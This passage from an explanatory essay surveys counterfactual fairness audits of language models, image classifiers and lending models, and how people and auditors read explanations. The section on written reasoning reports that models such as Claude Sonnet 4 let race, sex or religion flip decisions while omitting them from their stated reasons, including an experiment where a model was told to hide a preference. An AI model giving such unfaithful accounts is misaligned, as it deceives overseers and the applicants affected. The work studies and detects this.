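Other medical audits have found differences. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. Recommendations changed with race, income, housing and sexual or gender identity, without medical justification. Young and Matthews also report that in their earlier audit of emergency triage, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. In another study they cite,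 six models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their answers when the same request was repeated, so this noise could account for the lower flip rates but probably not the highest.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) separates the effect of gender from that of the name. One test changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another keeps her gender but changes "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", another name associated with black women. If changing the name alters as many answers as changing the gender, the gender test is weak evidence of gender bias. The audit leaves out pregnancy and other conditions where the patient's sex should affect the answer, much as Garg and colleagues avoid asymmetric comments. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changes only the patient's pronouns and compares the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

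### Names of chatbot users

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, tested whether ChatGPT treats its users differently according to their names, which it can store from earlier chats. The researchers took the first messages of about 1.1 million real conversations and generated new answers as if users with other names had sent them.

There is no single correct answer to most of these messages, so the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, look for pairs of answers that matched a harmful stereotype. One user had asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving a woman the first and a man the second would fit a stereotype. But if ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time for everyone, 25% of pairs will fit the stereotype by chance and another 25% will reverse it.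 The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair reverses it).

For random chats, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. It was above 2% when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories, but below 1% on every task for the other models. The quality of answers did not differ significantly. On selected tasks, bias was 3 to 12 times higher before the last stage of training, in which developers reward the model for preferred answers.

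The reliability of these rates depends on the model that judged the answers. When the researchers told GPT-4o which user had received which answer, it marked nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype, so they hid that information. Its ratings then correlated strongly with human ratings for gender (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but less well for comparisons of black and white users (0.67) and poorly for Hispanic and white users (0.34). The low rates of racial stereotypes are therefore less certain. OpenAI was also testing its own product on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the exact study. And changing a stored name doesn't show how ChatGPT responds to differences in the way people write.

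### What else does a name signal?

A name can suggest a person's class, age, religion or region as well as race and sex. Some names were common only in certain decades, and others are more common among richer families. So if a model treats two names differently, the auditor can't be sure that it responded to race. Using many names for each group averages out the effects of individual names, but it doesn't remove an overall difference in class between the groups' names. Young and Matthews used only two names per group for their own cases, while Vohra and Ravikiran used five for each combination of race and sex.

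Conversely, the model may not connect the name with the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 guessed "black" for 99% of users described as black, but for only 9% to 36% of users with distinctively black names, depending on the list of names. If swapping names doesn't change a model's output, that may therefore mean only that the model didn't infer race from the name.

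Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries or the law. They signalled race through names, stated descriptions, earlier conversations or dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced statistically clear differences in opposite directions. An auditor who relied on one signal would have disagreed with most signals about the direction of bias 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

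Dialect gave the most divergent results, partly because changing it also changes the request. The researchers had GPT-5 nano translate prompts into African American Vernacular English, and a speaker of the dialect checked the translations. The new prompts used simpler wording or shorter sentences, according to a standard readability formula, and readability was related to the models' answers in all nine combinations. OLMo2 never guessed that a user writing in this dialect was black, but its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It seems to have responded to the wording without inferring race. That may still harm black users who write this way, but it calls for a different remedy than bias against black names does.

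Having a second model rewrite a text creates similar problems. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a model propose attributes that might affect a decision, then write versions of each application with and without them. A quality check rejected 42% of the proposed attributes because the new versions also changed something else. Some odd versions remained, including a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation and a gender test that changed "Neil" to "Neila", a name so rare that it might affect the decision by itself.

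### Does the model's explanation mention the attribute?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An auditor can use a swap to check whether reading that reasoning is enough to detect discrimination. If changing only the name changes the decision, an accurate account of the reasons should mention the name or what it suggests.

Karvonen and Marks tested Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where black and female candidates got interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's race or sex. Neither was acknowledged in the written reasoning for any of these decisions. A few decisions may have flipped by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap in one direction.

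Arcuschin and colleagues made this check automatic and ran it on seven models acting as recruiters, loan officers and admissions officers. An attribute counts as an "unverbalized bias" if it passes two tests:

- Adding it changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other.
- The model gives it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Most of the effects they found were between 2 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic effects favoured minorities. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases that flipped. In one pair, it gave two explanations that would each look reasonable alone, calling the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem for one version of the applicant and saying that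 good credit outweighed it for the other.

To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants. In 40 tests, the model had to keep the preference out of its reasoning, and the method caught 34. In another 40, the model had to state the preference, and the method correctly excluded all 40.

Mentioning an attribute doesn't make a decision fair. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one racial attribute in 67.5% of its answers, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok sometimes treated a candidate's background as an advantage and sometimes described it as irrelevant. Because the method drops attributes that a model cites often, Grok could have fewer "unverbalized" biases than other models even if race affected its decisions just as much. The swap results are therefore the first place to look for an effect of race, whatever the explanation contains.

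### Editing faces

For photographs, the auditor needs a picture of the same person with, say, the features of the other sex. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) made such pictures from two public collections of faces, CelebA and LFW, using InstructPix2Pix, which edits images according to written instructions. Five people compared each edited picture with the original, checking features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline. Only 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs were kept.

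Even the pictures the researchers kept can differ in more than apparent sex. The editor tended to remove make-up when it made a woman's face look male. The researchers allowed this change, although make-up isn't a biological feature, because rejecting every such picture would have left too few. A classifier that reacts to make-up could therefore fail the test. Five other people later confirmed that the edits had nearly always changed the apparent sex and preserved blond hair, grey hair and smiles. They did not check other features that a classifier might use.

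The researchers then asked whether a classifier that passes this test also treats men and women equally as groups. The table gives results for classifying people in CelebA as blond or not blond. The researchers compared error rates for men and women separately among blond and non-blond people, and the table gives the larger of the two gaps in percentage points.

| Training method | Predictions that change with sex | Gap in error rates | Predictions that change with hair length |
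|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 15.3% |
| Matching each face with its edited version | 2.5% | 51.0 | 20.4% |
| Matching with a teacher network | 4.4% | 13.2 | 10.9% |

Training the network to give each face and its edited version the same internal scores greatly reduced the flips but slightly widened the gap between the groups. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which differ between men and women in these photographs but aren't caused by the facial features that the editor changes. The edited picture keeps the person's hair length, so a classifier can rely on hair length and still pass the flip test. Similarly, Dana's lender passes a flip test with Rule 2 because her postcode stays the same when her group changes.

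They also prove that if a classifier passes the test perfectly, the gap in error rates can't exceed the largest change that hair length (or another such feature) can make to its predictions, averaged over people with the same true label. Reducing the classifier's reliance on hair length should therefore bring the groups' error rates closer together.

Their remedy uses a network trained in the ordinary way as a teacher, because it relied less on hair length than the network trained on matched pairs. They average the teacher's internal scores for the original and edited pictures of each face, then train a new network to reproduce that average for both. The gap in error rates fell to 13.2 points, but accuracy also fell, from 95.5% to 93.1%. The method also reduced both the flips and the gap on the LFW photographs, where the task was to recognise smiles.

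The flip rates are less certain than they appear in the table. With 230 test pictures, the difference between 2.5% and 4.4% is about four faces. The researchers also made the training and test pictures with the same editor and instructions, so the networks may have learned partly to ignore traces left by the editor. Testing them on pictures from a different editor would show how much of the improvement remains.

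## How far can people and auditors rely on these explanations?

Under Rule 1, Dana is much more likely to complain if her lender says it would have approved her in group 0 than if it says she needed to earn 2,000 more. Researchers have studied such reactions by showing people different explanations of a model's decisions.

### Do people notice discrimination?

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers in the United States to judge a model that predicted whether defendants would commit another crime. The model, a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS criminal records, used race, age, the seriousness of the charge and earlier convictions. Each worker saw one of four kinds of explanation.

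| Explanation | What the worker read |
|---|---|
| Influence | How much each feature counts for or against any defendant, shown as plus and minus signs |
| Demographic | The share of past defendants in each category, such as each age band, who had the predicted outcome |
| Sensitivity | Which changes to this defendant's file would reverse the prediction |
| Case-based | The share of past defendants with identical files who had the predicted outcome |

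Half of the workers judged a model trained on the original data, and the other half judged a model trained on data adjusted to reduce racial bias. The adjustment moved the model's weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. Each worker rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Two of the six were for defendants for whom changing only race flipped the original model's prediction.

Workers rated the adjusted model as fairer and gave lower ratings to the cases that flipped. The sensitivity explanation exposed these cases best, which is unsurprising because it could show directly that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction. It separated the flipped cases from the others more clearly than the influence explanation did (p = 0.02). There was weaker evidence that case-based explanations also did better than influence explanations (p = 0.07).

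The flipped cases also differed from the others in that they all lay close to the model's threshold, and the original model was never more than 54% confident about them. One worker objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely half had reoffended. Low ratings for case-based explanations may therefore reflect weak evidence rather than race.

Workers' existing opinions also affected their ratings. About a third thought that using race was fair or had no firm view, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. Dodge and colleagues had to include these opinions in their analysis before they found that sensitivity explanations were especially effective at exposing the biased model. That result needs to be replicated because the study had only about 20 workers for each combination of model and explanation.

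People are much less likely to notice discrimination if the explanation never mentions the sensitive attribute. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, had people choose between pairs of job candidates and analysed the answers of 294 of them. Participants judged 20 pairs alone, 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, and 20 alone again. When a pair contained a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the candidate of one particular sex. About half of the participants also read counterfactual explanations, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better.

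Only eight participants mentioned a systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the assistant. The question was optional, so others may have noticed and not answered. The explanations were also false, because the assistant chose by sex and a better education would not have helped candidate B.

The explanations did seem to affect people's later choices. Participants who had seen only recommendations moved towards the sex that the assistant favoured, while those who had also read explanations moved away from it. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations provoked resistance to the assistant's preferences. This analysis used only pairs whose total scores were equal, which left 130 participants. Judging by the spread of the scores, most of them probably saw only one or two such pairs in each phase, so I would not base a policy on the reversal.

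Other studies suggest that general information about a system has less effect than a specific statement about one decision. In a hiring experiment with 716 people, Lima and colleagues (2025, *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*) found that telling participants that algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change their views. However, explanations can help when the reader can recognise the error. Kuhl and Bush cite a clinical study by Lee and Chew in which counterfactual explanations reduced over-reliance on the software by 21% compared with feature-importance scores. A clinician can check one diagnosis against medical knowledge, but a preference for men may not be visible in any single recommendation.

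### Explanations that hide an easier route

An explanation can also mislead experts. Many programs search for a counterfactual by changing the applicant's data in small steps, and they can stop before they find the nearest one.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this weakness. When the search starts from people's real data, it ends at distant counterfactuals, about equally far away on average for both groups. When the favoured group's data is first given a small, fixed change, the search ends at much closer ones for that group. In one example, the change shifts a man's age by half a year. A dishonest lender could show an auditor nearly equal distances, then make the small change to men's files before generating their advice.

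The table gives results for predicting violent crime in US communities, where a low-risk prediction is the favourable outcome. The protected group is communities with a black majority. Each row shows a different search method, and the distances are averages.

| Search method | Black-majority communities | Other communities | Other communities after the small change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
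| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20.1 times |
| Version that changes fewer features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 | 2.3 times |
| Search guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE, which offers several counterfactuals | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 | 4.5 times |

On the German credit data, the change shortened men's routes to approval by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2. The manipulated models were at most about three percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones, so poor accuracy would not reveal the manipulation. The bias was less well hidden in the DiCE model, where distances already differed by 14% before the change.

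The close counterfactuals existed, but the auditor's search failed to find them. A method guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual would avoid this problem, but such guarantees are hard to obtain for large networks. Slack and colleagues tested some simpler defences against the method of Wachter and colleagues. Starting the search from random points still left a 4.3-fold reduction when they trained the model with that defence in mind. Adding random noise to each starting point cut the reduction to 1.2-fold, but the model's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller model also helped, though the smaller model was less accurate.

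The manipulation assumes the lender knows which search the auditor will use. An auditor could keep the method secret, but public agencies often publish their tests so that companies know what the rules require. Slack and colleagues leave open whether a model trained to fool one search would fool another, so running several different searches is a sensible precaution.

Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation produced after training can certify that a model reasons fairly. This is a good reason not to accept an explanation as proof of fairness. But it doesn't weaken a finding of unfairness, because an auditor can confirm a reported flip in the model's decision by running the model on both inputs. If the auditor has the network's weights, a verifier can sometimes prove, without using explanations, that no flip exists.

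### Similar people, different advice

Even an honest lender may give similar applicants different advice. Suppose the lender uses Rule 2 and measures distance so that a difference of 10 in income counts as 1 and a change of postcode counts as 0.3. Dana earns 32 and needs 2 more, a distance of 0.2, so the lender advises her to raise her income. A neighbour who earns 30 needs 4 more, a distance of 0.4, so the lender advises the neighbour to move house. The neighbour's task is much more disruptive, although the two incomes differ by only 2.

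Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Fairness and Robustness of Contrasting Explanations*, treat this as a question of individual fairness. They add random noise to a person's data, find the nearest counterfactual for the original and the altered version, and measure how far apart the two counterfactuals are. For a classifier with a straight boundary and d features, with noise of variance 1 in each feature, they prove that

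expected squared distance between the counterfactuals = d − 1.

The nearest counterfactual is the point on the boundary directly opposite the input. Noise that moves the input straight towards or away from the boundary therefore doesn't change the counterfactual, but noise in the other d − 1 directions, where d is the number of features, moves it as far as it moves the input. Artelt and Hammer conclude that unfairness grows with the number of features.

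But when there are more features, the noise also moves the person further, by an expected squared distance of d. The counterfactuals are slightly closer together than the two versions of the person, which satisfies the inequality of Dwork and colleagues. So the theorem doesn't show that a straight boundary exaggerates small differences. Dana and her neighbour get different advice because their lender adds up absolute changes, which favours changing only one feature. Curved boundaries can also lead to different advice for similar people.

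The proposed remedy is to replace the nearest counterfactual with a plausible one, which must lie where the data contain enough real examples. In tests on three datasets, this always brought the counterfactuals closer together. The median distance fell from about 10 to about 2 for the wine data, but by only 4% to 8% for breast tumours and 9% to 14% for handwritten digits. None of these datasets involves decisions about applicants, so the size of the benefit for lending is unknown.

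Stability alone is easy to achieve. A lender could give every rejected applicant the same distant target, and the advice would be consistent but often useless. Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible rules out some possible answers, so the nearest remaining one is at least as far away. The excluded answers can include changes that expose a proxy, such as listing a woman as a "husband", so plausible counterfactuals are better suited to advising applicants than to auditing.

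### From one case to a pattern

Most explanations concern one decision, so someone has to choose which decisions to examine. Balkır and colleagues point out that users must already suspect a particular bias to choose well, which makes these methods less useful for finding unknown biases. In their review of language software, nearly all the studies they found applied explanations to only a few examples.

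The recidivism experiment shows how much the choice of cases matters. Only 23 of roughly 1,000 test cases flipped when race changed, but the researchers deliberately made flips a third of the six cases each worker saw. Anyone who generalised from those six would have greatly overestimated how often changing race changed the prediction. An auditor who drew 20 cases at random would have had a 63% chance of seeing no flips, and would have needed about 130 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

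Some patterns become visible only when someone counts decisions across many cases. In the hiring experiment, each recommendation looked reasonable because the favoured candidate was better on at least one qualification. But each participant saw 14 mixed-sex pairs, and the assistant chose the same sex in all of them. The probability of that happening by coin toss is about 1 in 8,000. A tally would have revealed the bias, which almost nobody reported after reading the cases one by one.

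Readers also need relevant knowledge to judge an explanation. Balkır and colleagues describe a hate speech detector that wrongly flags posts in which members of a group use a reclaimed slur among themselves. An explanation that highlights the slur would seem to justify the flag to a reader who doesn't know about this use. Balkır and colleagues recommend more work on combining explanations of single cases into general findings, and mention Anchors, a method that states a rule and the set of cases to which it applies.

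### What researchers claim for explanations

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) sorts the claims that 175 papers make about explanations and fairness into seven types. The broadest is that explanations help to achieve fairness, without specifying which kind or for whom. Explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. An auditor can compare approval rates without them, and Rule 1 is unfair even though it is a single line that anyone can read.

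The table gives five narrower claims and a caveat for each.

| Claim: explanations help people to | Caveat |
|---|---|
| Report unfairness | A model that gives the sensitive attribute little weight may still use its proxies |
| Find its source | The answer depends on the definition of fairness built into the method |
| Reduce it | Removing differences between groups can make a model worse for a minority |
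| Judge whether a model is fair | Whoever produces the explanations can choose ones that hide a problem |
| See a model as fairer | Learning about a bias can make people see it as less fair |

The remaining claim is that explanations let people build their own ideas of fairness into a system.

Deck and colleagues criticise contrastive explanations for relying on a moral assumption that their users rarely state. A flip test that leaves Dana's postcode unchanged treats the link between group and postcode as irrelevant. They draw on the legal and computing scholar Reuben Binns to argue that ignoring such links makes sense if group differences come from personal choices, but not if they come from injustice. An auditor who reports that a model passed the test should therefore say which of these causes they assumed.

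The caveat about reducing unfairness matters to developers who retrain models on cases where the prediction flips. For example, the language of hate speech varies with the group it targets. If a developer forces a detector to treat all groups' texts alike, the detector may learn the patterns that work for the largest group and miss abuse of smaller ones.

Making people see a model as fairer is a doubtful goal, because a good explanation should lower their opinion of Rule 1. Deck and colleagues also quote a study by Shulner-Tal and colleagues in which people tended to consider a system fair when it gave them a favourable result, almost regardless of the style of explanation. A lender that surveyed only its successful applicants could therefore get high fairness ratings for an unfair rule.

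### Sending suspect decisions to a person

Mamman, Basri and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiasing on the Fly*, propose using counterfactuals while a model is in use. When an application arrives, a program tries the other combinations of protected attributes and leaves everything else unchanged. If none of them changes the outcome, the model's decision stands. Otherwise, the program sends the case, the altered versions and an explanation of the model's predictions to a human reviewer, who can accept or overrule the decision.

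These alternatives are called counterfactual explanations, but the procedure is a flip test on several attributes at once, so it would catch Dana's rejection under Rule 1 but not under Rule 2. It would also flag applicants from group 1 whom the college admitted by correcting for a distorted test, and a reviewer who didn't know about the distortion might reverse a fair decision.

The choice of attributes determines the reviewers' workload. With two sexes, five racial categories and six age bands, each application has 59 alternatives, and one changed outcome is enough to flag the decision. Mamman and colleagues list education level as a possible protected attribute. An employer who included it would flag many decisions that depend on education for legitimate reasons.

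Audits also flag people who benefited, including about nine in ten of those flagged in the hiring audit based on census data. Employers would need to tell reviewers whether to withdraw these people's offers, extend offers to similar applicants from the other group, or change nothing.

The proposal also relies on reviewers to recognise and correct discrimination, and Mamman and colleagues have not yet built or tested the system. Its reviewers would have an advantage over the participants in the hiring experiment, because they would see from the altered versions that a protected attribute had changed the outcome. That kind of statement was the most effective in the recidivism experiment, but a third of the workers there did not object to using race, and reviewers who agree with them might let the decisions stand. An employer could check for this by including cases with known answers and comparing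 how often reviewers overrule the model for each group.

Applicants may care more about being able to challenge a decision than about knowing that a person oversees the system. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* describes a loan experiment with 267 people. Participants saw the process as fairer when they could contest the decision, and explanations improved their view of the information they received, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. An appeal would also let Dana object to the postcode penalty under Rule 2, which the automatic check would never flag.
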